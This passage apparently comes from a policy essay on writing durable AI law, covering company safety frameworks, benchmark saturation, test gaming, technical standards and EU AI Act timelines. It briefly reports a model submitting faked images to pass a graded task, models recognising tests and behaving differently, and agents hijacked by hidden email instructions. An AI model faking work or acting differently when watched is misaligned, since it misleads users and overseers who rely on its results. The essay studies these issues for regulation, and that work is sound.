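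### What older management-based rules achieved

Coglianese and Lazer explain when management-based rules like these make sense. If a regulator can measure the harm cheaply, it should set a limit and let companies choose how to meet it. If companies use similar, stable technology, the regulator can prescribe that technology. Management-based rules are most useful when neither condition holds, because the companies then know much more than the regulator about what could go wrong and how to prevent it.

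Advanced AI fits this description fairly well. A regulator can't count catastrophes that haven't happened, and the technology changes too quickly for the regulator to prescribe specific safety measures. But the same lack of knowledge makes it hard to tell whether a company's plan is good.

They examined three American programmes. Food processors, including the meat plants, had to write and follow their own plans for controlling contamination. Users of dangerous chemicals had to analyse how accidents might happen and follow written procedures to prevent them. Large users of toxic chemicals in Massachusetts had to plan how to use less, but they did not have to carry out their plans, and the plans stayed confidential.

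Compliance in the food programmes was poor. Three years after the rules for fish processors took effect, most processors' plans still violated them. Inspectors visited each processor about once a year and looked at a single product line. In roughly half of those visits the line was not running, so they could check only paperwork. When the Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth, it found significant violations in 44, and in 42 of those the company had not fully analysed the hazards.

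The results were better than these figures suggest. Salmonella in meat and poultry fell by 10 to 60 per cent, depending on the product, and illness from seven major food-borne bacteria fell by 23 per cent between 1996 and 2001. Damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40 per cent between 1987 and 1997. Massachusetts companies cut their use of toxic chemicals by 41 per cent in the 1990s and their toxic emissions by 87 per cent.

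None of these comparisons controls for other causes, as Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge. Several other New England states also reduced toxic emissions faster than the national average without such a programme. The first federal rule on chemical accidents dates from 1992, so half of the period covered by the damage claims came before it. The evidence suggests that making companies plan can help even when many of them do it badly, but it doesn't show how much it helps.

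It also helps less with AI than with food. A food regulator can test meat for Salmonella to see whether the plans are working. An AI regulator has no such measure for most catastrophic risks, so it has to judge the plan itself, which is what the meat inspectors were least able to do. Two of the meat inspectors' largest offices expected to need up to five more years to read every plan. Coglianese and Lazer warned that such delays leave companies either stuck with old plans until someone reviews the new ones or working for years under plans nobody has checked.

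AI regulators have the advantage of overseeing few companies. The federal rules on chemical accidents covered tens of thousands of sites, while only a small number of developers meet California's revenue and computation thresholds. An office with a dozen capable specialists could read every revision of every framework. New York's office is still far from that size. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported the office's first full-time hire in September 2026, little more than three months before the law takes effect. The state's attorney general announced an enforcement team in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

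### Drafting against weaker revisions

The simplest protection is to specify what a framework must contain. A list of topics, as in California, makes a company write something about each. The EU Code goes further by requiring safeguards for each risk tier, so a company can't name a danger without saying what it would do about it. METR (2025) published a template that marks which parts of a framework come from the Code, including the triggers for reassessment and the changelog. But detailed content requirements can make the law prescriptive again. In October 2026 the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal analysis with a detailed checklist, mostly about one measure on who in a company is responsible for risk. Coglianese and Lazer warn that companies may come to treat this kind of optional guidance as binding and lose the freedom the law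 meant to give them.

When a company publishes its reasons for changing its safety rules, outsiders can see where it has weakened them, provided that it lists every change. OpenAI left a change off its list, and Adler found it only by comparing the texts. A law could require companies to publish a marked-up comparison with each new version, as Anthropic (2026) already does, and to keep an archive of the promises they replace. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) keeps the original wording of goals that the company has completed or changed, so outsiders can check whether it met them.

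SB 53 lets a company change its framework, release a model the next day and explain the change four weeks later. The law could instead require 30 days' notice before a weaker promise takes effect, while letting stronger ones apply immediately. That would have delayed Anthropic's change on insiders until after the release of Claude Opus 4, unless the company had postponed the model.

Outside reviewers can check both a company's safety rules and its conduct. The bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024 required annual independent audits, but SB 53 does not (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). In July 2026, Illinois's governor signed a law modelled on those of California and New York (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). It requires yearly third-party audits of developers' safety practices (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois' Landmark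 AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*).

Coglianese and Lazer point out that auditors have an incentive to please the companies that pay them, so the regulator has to supervise the auditors too. One remedy is to let someone other than the company choose the auditor. Anthropic (2026) gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose its directors, the power to approve external reviewers of its risk reports. A statute could give that power to the regulator. Auditors also need authority to say that a revision to a company's safety rules is inadequate, because a company that has lowered its standards can pass an audit that checks only whether it followed them.

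None of this stops a company from openly adopting a weaker framework and honestly explaining why. Only a minimum standard set by law can do that. The original RAISE bill had one, a ban on deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", whatever the developer's framework said, but the final law dropped it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of what the original bill allowed.

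The EU Code sets a partial minimum by requiring frameworks to be at least "state-of-the-art" and to keep systemic risks acceptable. But signatories write their own criteria for acceptable risk, and the state of the art could decline if the leading developers relaxed their promises together. All three have already made or dropped promises with their competitors in mind. They argue that restraint is pointless unless rivals show it too, which is a good reason for a legal minimum that applies to everyone.

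A ban on unreasonable risk would not become outdated, but it is nearly as vague as the duty to be safe. A firmer floor would forbid a company to remove a safeguard unless it put something at least as effective in its place. The Code already encourages regulators to accept alternative methods with "equal or superior" safety outcomes. Applied to revisions, a floor might read:

> A developer may replace or remove a safeguard in its framework only if an independent reviewer approved by the regulator finds that protection against the same risk will be at least as strong.

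A company could still swap an obsolete filter for a better one in weeks. It could also drop a safeguard against a danger that had disappeared, since protection would be no weaker without it. But a company would have a reason to promise little in its first framework, so the regulator would need the power to reject a weak one.

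## Tests and benchmarks written into requirements

A reviewer needs a test to decide whether a new safeguard is at least as strong as the old one, and so does anyone who enforces a limit on error rates or dangerous answers. In AI the test is often a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a method of scoring them. A limit on dangerous answers could stay sensible for decades, but the benchmark used to enforce it may be useless within a year because it has become too easy, it no longer resembles the way people use the product, or companies have built their products to pass it.

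### Benchmarks that stop distinguishing between models

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the leading models all score about the same on it, usually near the top of the scale. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured this for 60 language-model benchmarks with an index that runs from 0 to 1:

$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\mathrm{SE}}$$

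Here $s_1$ and $s_5$ are the best and fifth-best scores, and SE is the standard error, which indicates how far two such scores could differ by chance. Suppose the best model scores 95 per cent and the fifth-best 92. On a test with 400 questions, the index is 0.86, which counts as high saturation. With 10,000 questions, the same scores give 0.48, because a three-point gap is then less likely to be due to chance.

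Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored at least 0.7. Among those less than two years old, 43 per cent were already saturated, compared with 55 per cent of those more than five years old. The rise with age is not statistically significant, but a legislature that needs two to four years to write a law could still find that the benchmark it chose is saturated before the law is finished. Akhtar and colleagues also found that larger tests were less saturated, although this follows partly from their formula, in which more questions mean a smaller standard error.

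*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) says the life cycle of a benchmark has shrunk to months, and recommends starting with tests on which the best models score between 0.1 and 10 per cent. The Remote Labor Index, which started in that range, gives AI agents 240 real freelance projects, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the work. The best agent managed 2.5 per cent in October 2025 and 16.1 per cent in July 2026, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). If a requirement written in October 2025 had imposed extra duties on any agent scoring above 10 per cent, its threshold would have been four times the best score at the time, and the best agent would still have passed it within nine months.

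Security tests have become outdated even faster. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks and tests whether models can break into them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that a model first completed an attack on a small, weakly defended network in April 2026. By December, two OpenAI models had broken into AISI's hardest network in every completed run. AISI had spent five months building that network, and the models beat it the first time they tried. The institute's chief executive had expected it "to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave them extra access, so the result may overstate the danger to a real company. Even so, AISI no longer has a network hard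 enough to show what these models can't do.

A test's results become imprecise before the test fails completely. In early 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the test suite had so few tasks hard enough for the model that the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. A regulator could not have told from this estimate whether a rule that starts at 24 hours covered the model. In May, METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its suite at the time. METR has since added harder tasks, but Kinniment and colleagues still describe the capabilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure".

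Saturation isn't always a problem for a law. If every new car passes a brake test, the test may no longer help buyers choose between cars, but the rule has probably worked. Akhtar and colleagues likewise accept that saturation can mean models have mastered a task. Saturation becomes a problem when a rule treats failing a test as a sign of safety, for example by exempting any model that can't break into a certain test network. Once all the leading models can break in, the rule covers all of them, and the test can't show which is more dangerous.

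### Tests that no longer resemble real use

A test can keep distinguishing between products and still measure the wrong thing. Coglianese writes in The Regulatory Review that US regulators first tested air bags with dummies the size of an average man. Air bags that passed turned out to endanger children and smaller adults, so the government had to develop a more sophisticated test.

AI benchmarks tend to consist of tasks that a computer can grade, but much real work can't be graded that way. Epoch AI therefore tried leading models on its own staff's tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two models at the top of its index of benchmark scores. METR found a similar gap when it asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its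 staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A high score on an automatically graded test is therefore weak evidence that a system can do a job.

Automatic graders can go out of date too. The Center for AI Safety, which helped create the Remote Labor Index, tried replacing its human judges with AI graders calibrated on older models. 新智元 reports that these graders overrated one newer model almost threefold and another about two and a half times. In one 3D-modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of the finished object, and a judge could discover this only by opening the 3D file. A law that fixed the questions and the pass mark but allowed automatic grading could become much easier to satisfy without any change to its text.

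### Volkswagen and the laboratory test

Volkswagen's emissions software is the best-documented case of building a product to a test. In the official emissions test, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory through a set sequence of speeds. Volkswagen installed software that detected the test and temporarily reduced the engine's output of nitrogen oxides. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, says nearly 11 million vehicles worldwide were affected by what it calls illegal emissions controls (ICCT, 2025).

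ICCT commissioned scientists at West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars on ordinary roads. Scientific American's *The Science behind the Volkswagen Emissions Scandal* explains that they fitted the cars with portable equipment that recorded emissions continuously. Of the two Volkswagens, one emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxide and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). Yet Fortune (2015) reported that similar cars passed the official test in California's laboratory. Coglianese says Volkswagen evaded the American standard for seven years.

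US law also banned "defeat devices", so Volkswagen could not defend itself by pointing out that its cars met the limit in official tests. Without that ban, prosecutors would have had a much harder case.

The problem went well beyond one company. An ICCT white paper reviewed 1,400 tests that European authorities carried out under controlled conditions. Emissions exceeded the level ICCT considers suspicious in 85 per cent of tests on cars built to the older Euro 5 standard, and in 77 per cent of tests on Euro 6 cars that predated on-road testing. A suspicious result doesn't prove cheating, because a manufacturer can also tune an engine only for the temperatures and speeds used in the laboratory. That helps a car pass a fixed test almost as well as cheating does.

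In September 2017, the EU began requiring on-road tests for new car models in addition to the laboratory test. The legal limit for Euro 6 diesel cars was 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. In the first phase, the Commission let cars emit up to 2.1 times as much on the road, a ratio that ICCT calls a conformity factor, so a car could pass at 168 milligrams. Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued. In 2018, the EU's General Court held that the Commission had in effect raised a limit that only the legislature could change. The Court of Justice overturned that judgment in 2022 because the cities had no right to bring the case, and it left open whether the Commission had exceeded its powers. A rule that lets an official replace a test is likely to cause the same dispute, since a new test with a new pass mark can amount to a new limit.

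AI developers can tailor a model to a test without writing any special software. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) compares a model trained for a benchmark to a student coached for a university entrance exam. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, increasingly reflected whether a model had seen the relevant code in training. Models also sometimes recognise a test and may then behave differently.

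### Benchmarks in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act does not name a benchmark. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which "indicators and benchmarks" can help to establish. The Commission must supplement these when necessary to reflect the state of the art. *Recital 111* adds that the benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and the associated systemic risk. The best-known trigger, training computation, is a proxy that requires no benchmark.

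One way to fill this gap is to combine many benchmarks. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's science service (JRC), proposes doing this with principal components analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for most of the differences between models. That combination serves as a single measure of capability, and a regulator could retire a saturated benchmark and add a harder one without starting again. However, a general measure gives little information about particular dangers. A companion JRC study finds that safety benchmarks are still developing, and proposes using them together with capability scores and reserving the most expensive safety tests for the models that seem to need them.

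Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, from December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Providers must declare their systems' accuracy and the measures they used, and the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy. This keeps the requirement separate from the test, but the article sets no minimum level. A recruitment company could declare 95 per cent accuracy on a measure that suits its product, and an inspector could not tell from the article whether that was enough. Such wording can last a long time, but it is hard to enforce until someone supplies a figure and a method.

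### Redrafting the chatbot rule

A law can state a definite result and still leave the test outside. The invented chatbot rule from the start does only half of this:

> The company must keep the chatbot's rate of dangerous answers below 1 per cent, as measured by the test in the 2026 edition of Standard S.

The phrase "below 1 per cent" has no meaning apart from the test, because the sentence doesn't say 1 per cent of what. If Standard S contained mostly harmless questions, almost any chatbot would pass. A useful check is whether someone who had never seen the test could say what would breach the rule. With coverage and date left as they were, a redraft might read:

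> 1. In ordinary use, the chatbot must provide dangerous help in fewer than 1 per cent of the cases where people ask for it, whether by answering or by acting for the user.
> 2. The Testing Office measures this with a numbered test suite. It publishes the method but not the test items.
> 3. The Office must replace a suite that no longer represents ordinary use or no longer identifies chatbots that exceed the limit. It sets each pass mark to match paragraph 1, and publishes how the same reference chatbots score on the old and new suites.
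> 4. A result expires after six months, or sooner if the company changes the model, its tools or its safeguards in a way that could raise the rate.
> 5. Passing the test is evidence of compliance but does not prove it. A company must not make a chatbot behave more safely in tests than in ordinary use.

If chatbots have become agents by 2029, paragraph 1 still covers them, and the Office can add tasks in which the agent has access to a bank account. The Office can add these tasks without a vote of the legislature, but it can't change the limit that the legislature voted on. Article 84 of the AI Act requires the Commission to designate "Union AI testing support structures" (European Commission's *Article 84*), so a named testing body would have a precedent in EU law.

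Version numbers matter because results from different suites may not be comparable. METR labels its suites 1.0 and 1.1 and keeps the older results available. The reference chatbots in paragraph 3 serve a similar purpose. Suppose an unchanged 2026 chatbot provides dangerous help on 1 per cent of the old items and 3 per cent of the new ones. If both suites cover the same kinds of request, the new items are harder, and keeping the pass mark at 1 per cent would make the rule three times as strict. The Office should set it at about 3 per cent. But if the score rose because the old suite had not tested actions, the old pass mark was too lenient, and the Office shouldn't carry that leniency over. The Office would need a sample of real use to tell which case applies, and it would have to publish its reasoning to avoid a dispute like the one over the conformity factor.

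People can also serve as the baseline, which suits tasks that professionals already do, such as the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Human performance changes slowly, but measuring it is harder than it sounds. METR times only the people who finish a task, and ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raised the models' time horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A law that relies on a human baseline should therefore specify who the people are and how to treat their failed attempts.

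Keeping the test items unpublished stops companies from training on them directly, but it isn't enough by itself. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, although only four of their 60 were private. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, and replacing items regularly probably helps more than keeping them secret. Secrecy also makes a result harder to contest, so a company that fails should at least be able to ask an independent expert to inspect the items.

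The number of items a test needs can be a serious burden. A chatbot with a failure rate exactly at the 1 per cent limit would get through 300 items without a failure only about 5 per cent of the time, so a clean run is fairly good evidence of compliance. But a chatbot with a failure rate of 0.5 per cent, well within the law, would do so only 22 per cent of the time. If the test had 3,000 items and allowed up to 20 failures, the first chatbot would pass less than 4 per cent of the time and the second about 92 per cent. The Office would have to write or collect thousands of good items and regularly replace many of them.

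Expiry dates are needed even for a model that never changes, because users can improve how it performs or find new ways around its filters months after it passes its test. For example, in the July round of the Remote Labor Index, the testers added a second agent that checked the first one's work and sent it back for correction, which helped turn a larger budget into better work. Six months is a judgement, not a figure from research, but METR says a time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, so retesting that often looks feasible. Retesting after every minor update would be much harder to justify, which is why paragraph 4 refers to changes that could raise the rate.

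Paragraph 5 serves the same purpose as the ban on defeat devices. It takes away some of companies' certainty, because a chatbot can pass every test and still break the law. A legislature could soften this by penalizing only companies that knew, or should have known, that their chatbot behaved worse in ordinary use, and by requiring the others only to fix the problem. Enforcement would depend on evidence from outside the test, such as complaints, samples of real conversations with personal details removed, or a government buyer's own tests.

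The Office would need money and staff for all this, and it would have to start building each new test suite before the previous one fails. At AISI's pace, a hard new test takes five months to build, and models may beat it on the first day.

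## References to technical standards and to the state of the art

A requirement can depend on outside documents other than tests. The invented chatbot rule relied on "the 2026 edition of Standard S", and real laws refer in the same way to documents on how to weld a pressure vessel or how much solvent a factory's air may contain. Lawyers call this incorporation by reference. The legislature writes a short rule and relies on engineers or scientists to supply the technical detail.

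A static reference points to one dated edition of the document, and a dynamic reference points to whichever edition is current. If a standards body revised Standard S in 2028 to cover agents, a company under a static reference would still have to pass the 2026 test. Under a dynamic reference, it would have to meet the new edition, even if no legislator or regulator had looked at it. A drafter can also use a state-of-the-art clause, which names no document and requires whatever good current practice requires.

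### Why American rules cite dated editions

US federal agencies refer to thousands of private standards, almost always by dated edition. Under the rules of the Office of the Federal Register, each reference covers only the edition the Office approved, not later revisions.

One reason is that an agency normally has to publish a proposed rule and consider comments on it, and a dynamic reference would let a private committee change the rule without either step. American courts have also been wary of letting private groups make law for others. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a statute that let the larger coal producers set wages and hours for the rest. A dated edition also gives companies fair notice, because they can look it up and know what the law requires of them.

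Congress has made exceptions, including one for the United States Pharmacopeia, a privately published book of quality standards for medicines. The federal drug statute has referred to the book and "any supplement" to it since 1938, so a dynamic reference can work in American law when the outside body has earned enough trust.

Elsewhere, agencies work around outdated references by not enforcing them. If an employer follows a newer edition of a safety standard that protects workers at least as well as the one cited in the rule, inspectors from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) treat the breach of the rule as trivial and impose no penalty. Employers can therefore adopt the newer edition, but OSHA can't use this policy to make them do so.

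### Workplace exposure limits

OSHA's limits on chemicals in workplace air show how far a dated reference can fall behind the standard it cites. The law that created OSHA in 1970 gave it two years to adopt existing standards without the usual rulemaking. In 1971 it took roughly 400 limits from a list that a professional association, the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists, had published in 1968, and about two dozen more from a national standards body. The association has revised its list every year since, but OSHA said in 2014 that 95 per cent of its own limits had not changed since 1971.

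Some limits became hard to measure. The limit for silica dust on construction sites was a particle count, but laboratories had stopped counting particles and weighed the dust instead. Inspectors had to convert between the two measures until a new rule replaced the limit in 2016.

OSHA did try to update the list all at once. In 1989 it issued a rule covering 428 substances, which lowered 212 limits, added 164 new ones and left 52 unchanged. Unions sued over limits they thought too weak, and industry groups sued over limits they thought too strict. In *AFL-CIO v. OSHA* (1992), a federal appeals court struck down the whole rule, which brought the 1971 limits back into force. The court accepted that OSHA could cover many substances in one rule, but said it had to show for each substance that existing exposure posed a significant risk, that the new limit would reduce that risk, and that the affected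 industries could feasibly comply. OSHA had mostly relied on general findings instead.

OSHA had never made those findings for the old limits either, because the 1970 law had exempted it. The shortcut for adopting outside standards expired after two years, and every revision since has had to go through the full procedure. GAO found in 2012 that OSHA took more than seven years on average to issue a standard. The static reference did harm mainly because the list was much easier to adopt than to replace.

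A dynamic reference would have kept the limits current, but it would also have turned the association's figures into law without anyone outside the association checking them. In 1988 the researchers Barry Castleman and Grace Ziem found that unpublished communications from companies had been important in setting the association's limits for 104 substances. As a compromise, American rules now require the safety data sheet for a chemical to show the association's limit beside the legal one, so that workers can at least see the difference.

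### The AI Act's late standards

EU product law also cites dated editions of standards, but companies don't have to follow them. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a standard, checks the result, and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A product that follows the cited standard is then presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. According to the European Commission, public authorities then have the burden of proving that the product does not comply. A company may use another method if it can show that the method meets the law. Unlike the old American headlamp rule, an outdated European standard therefore doesn't keep better products off the market.

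References to standards still go out of date. In a decision on gymnastic equipment published in April 2026, the European Commission (2026) recorded that it had requested standards in September 2012 and that the standards body had replaced its 2008 standard for asymmetric bars with a 2024 edition.

For AI, the Commission made its request in May 2023, when Parliament and the member states were still negotiating the Act. It asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies that work together, to cover ten areas by 30 April 2025, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) describes "significant delays" that the two bodies reported in September 2024. The decision replaced the first request with one that matched the final Act and set a new deadline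 ten weeks later, on 31 August 2025, which CEN and CENELEC also missed.

The standards expert Adam Leon Smith gives several reasons. The committee was one of the largest and most diverse in memory, and it had to reach consensus with limited resources. It also had to write standards in areas where there was "no existing state of the art". This last problem is the most serious for the Act's design, because harmonised standards usually record what an industry already does well, and the Commission was asking the committee to invent the practice as well. The committee couldn't adopt the international standard for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001, because the Commission thought its goals and definitions didn't match the Act's.

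Standards are often late in EU law. Smith points out that makers of connected radio equipment had no harmonised standard for certain cybersecurity duties until 2025, so nearly all had to plan for expensive outside assessment. Revising a cement standard has taken more than a decade.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to finish the AI standards by the last quarter of 2026. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* says that a small group of experts would complete six of the most delayed drafts before passing them to the working groups. If the public consultation on a draft went well, the bodies would skip the final vote and deal with any comments in the next edition, which they would start immediately after publishing the first. This saves months, but companies may have to build their systems around a text that its drafters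 already know needs changes.

The first of these standards, EN 18286, describes a quality management system for companies that provide AI systems. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. The citation came almost 41 months after the first request. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced that the standard "changes everything". It does give companies a definite way to organise and document their work. However, the Commission's request had described harmonised standards as "technology-neutral and performance-based", and EN 18286 is management-based. It supports Article 17 of the Act, on quality management, and a company can run an excellent quality system without knowing how accurate a hiring tool has to be.

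The request also contains an outdated reference. It requires the committee to keep its standards consistent with a 2001 directive on product safety that the EU had repealed six months earlier. This does no harm because, under the law that repealed the directive, references to the old text count as references to the new one. Drafters can easily copy that provision. They can also follow the request's instruction to avoid "normative reference chains", in which one standard refers to a second that refers to a third. If each reference has its own date, a reader may have to assemble several editions, some of them withdrawn, to find out what one sentence of the law means.

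### Start dates that depend on standards

The duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III of the AI Act were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. By late 2025 the standards clearly would not be ready in time, and in November the Commission proposed amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under the wording quoted in William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025), the high-risk duties would apply only after the Commission confirmed that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available.

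According to Niestadt (2026) in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, the duties would apply to Annex III systems six months after the Commission's confirmation and to regulated products twelve months after it. If no confirmation came, they would apply on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

The legislators kept those last two dates but removed the link. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to late standards and guidance and to member states' delays in setting up their supervisory authorities. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Annex III duties would have begun.

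SMEunited, which represents small businesses, had argued for the link because small companies need standards and official guidance to rely on before the rules apply. Large companies can pay lawyers to work out what "appropriate" accuracy means, but small ones may have to wait for a standard. The link also means that the legislature doesn't have to amend the law each time a committee runs late. But Ireland called fixed dates "essential to provide legal certainty" in the Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026). Denmark also favoured fixed dates, but wanted the guidance to appear at least six months before the duties applied. The industry association CCIA Europe proposed the same dates that the legislators chose.

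Making a start date depend on the progress of standards has another drawback. Many of the experts who write standards work for companies that will have to follow them, so these experts get some control over when their employers' duties begin. The Commission would also have had control, since it would have decided which measures were "adequate".

In practice the two designs differed less than the debate suggested. Because the proposal had final dates, the link could only have brought the duties forward. If the remaining standards had arrived at the end of December 2026, and the Commission had taken three months to cite them, as it did with EN 18286, and then immediately confirmed that they were adequate, the Annex III duties would have started around the end of September 2027, two months before the fixed date. Another two months' delay would have erased the difference. If the standards are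 still missing in December 2027, companies will face the duties without them under either design, unless the EU postpones the dates again. SMEunited's worry would have been justified only if the link had no final date, because a committee that never finished could then have suspended the law for ever.

If the standards bodies fail to deliver, the AI Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" that give the same presumption of conformity. This would at least put a public authority in charge of the work, although the Commission would need much the same experts and would also have no established practice to draw on.

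Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU wasted the opportunity. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and writes that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". She thinks the real problem was that the Act demanded too much of high-risk systems. The consumer organisation BEUC also objected to the delay, but because it leaves people unprotected for longer. Both are right that a later date doesn't make the duties clearer. But the extra time has some value if the standards are ready before it ends, and Niestadt reports a Commission estimate that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million.

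Each month of delay also adds to the number of exempt high-risk systems. Under the Act's transitional rules, a provider that lawfully puts one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the duties begin can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply eventually. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could stay outside the rules for years, and its maker would have a reason not to improve it.

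### The three levels in German law

A state-of-the-art clause avoids relying on a dated edition of a standard or waiting for a standards committee to act. German law has used such clauses for decades, with three levels of strictness.

| Wording | What a company must match | How an authority finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Generally accepted rules of technology | Methods that most practitioners accept and have proved in use | It asks practitioners or consults published standards |
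| State of the art | The most advanced methods that have been shown to work, even if few companies use them | It has to settle disputes between engineers |
| State of science and technology | The precautions that the latest science considers necessary, even if nobody can build them yet | It has to settle disputes between scientists |

Suppose a company wants to sell an agent that reads customers' email, and attackers can hijack such agents by hiding instructions in a message. The accepted rules require the filter that most of its competitors use. The state of the art requires the best defence that anyone has shown to work, even if competitors have not adopted it. If scientists consider a reliable defence necessary and none exists, the company could still sell the agent under either of those levels, but not under the state of science and technology.

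Germany's Atomic Energy Act uses the strictest wording. In the 1970s a neighbour challenged the licence for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. The administrative court in Münster doubted that the Act was constitutional, because parliament had not itself decided whether Germany should have such reactors, and referred the question to the Federal Constitutional Court. The Constitutional Court upheld the Act in August 1978. It set out the three levels and acknowledged that accepted rules, though the easiest to establish, always lag behind technical progress, and that the stricter clauses draw officials and judges into technical controversies.

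The court nevertheless thought that open wording protected people better, because a safety level fixed in detail by parliament would hold back protection as knowledge advanced. An open clause achieves what the court called a "dynamic protection of fundamental rights". It didn't demand absolute safety, and it held that citizens must accept risks so remote that practical reason can discount them.

This reasoning answers the objection that a legislature must spell everything out, but someone still has to determine what the state of the art is. In 1985, in a case about a planned nuclear plant at Wyhl, Germany's Federal Administrative Court held that assessing the risk was primarily the executive's job and that judges shouldn't substitute their own assessment. Officials then tend to write their assessment down. For air pollution, the federal government turns "state of the art" into emission limits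 in a document called TA Luft. It issued one edition in 2002 and the next in 2021, so in practice the requirements for most factories stayed the same for nineteen years, although in principle the statutory standard kept changing with the technology.

### Where the AI Act uses the same words

Under Article 8 of the AI Act, high-risk systems must meet their requirements in light of the "generally acknowledged state of the art". This phrase mixes the first two German levels, since "generally acknowledged" suggests common practice and "state of the art" suggests the most advanced. In its 2025 request for standards, the European Commission chose a definition closer to the first level. It defined the state of the art as a developed stage of technical capability, based on consolidated findings, "which is accepted as good practice in technology", and added that this does not necessarily include the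 latest research.

Other provisions are worded less cautiously. Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", without the words "generally acknowledged". The 2026 amendments banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban can also cover a system not meant for this if it lacks adequate safeguards. According to a recital, safeguards are adequate if they match "state-of-the-art measures" and demonstrably work. Without the second condition, providers with poor filters could comply if the whole industry's filters were equally poor.

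None of these clauses is as strict as the highest German level, under which a company would have to wait until science had found an adequate precaution. The Act bans some practices outright, but for the uses it permits, it requires only what the field can already do. Smith's point about missing practice therefore applies here too. If nobody has yet established a good way to supervise an agent, a duty to follow generally acknowledged practice requires very little.

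Dated standards also limit how far the clauses' requirements can change. Once the Official Journal cites a standard, companies that follow it keep the presumption of conformity until the Commission withdraws or restricts the citation. If good practice has advanced by 2030 but EN 18286:2026 is still the cited edition, an authority would have to prove that a company following it had broken the law. The requirements under Article 8's open clause would then change much more slowly than its wording suggests, as happened with TA Luft.

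### Adaptability and fair notice

People should be able to find out what the law requires before they are punished for breaking it. A dated standard gives them good notice if they can read it. European standards usually cost money, and in March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards. People also have an interest in how standards are developed. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) shows that this was still a subject of complaint in late November.

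State-of-the-art clauses give weaker notice, but how much this matters depends on when the authority judges compliance. At Kalkar, the operator had to obtain a licence first, so if officials thought its precautions out of date, it would learn this from a refusal rather than a fine. Most providers of Annex III systems assess their own compliance, start selling, and may learn years later that their idea of the state of the art was wrong. The Kalkar decision is therefore a better argument for open wording in approvals than in penalties. To impose a penalty, a regulator should have to show either that it had already published what it considers good practice or that the company knew its own practice fell short.

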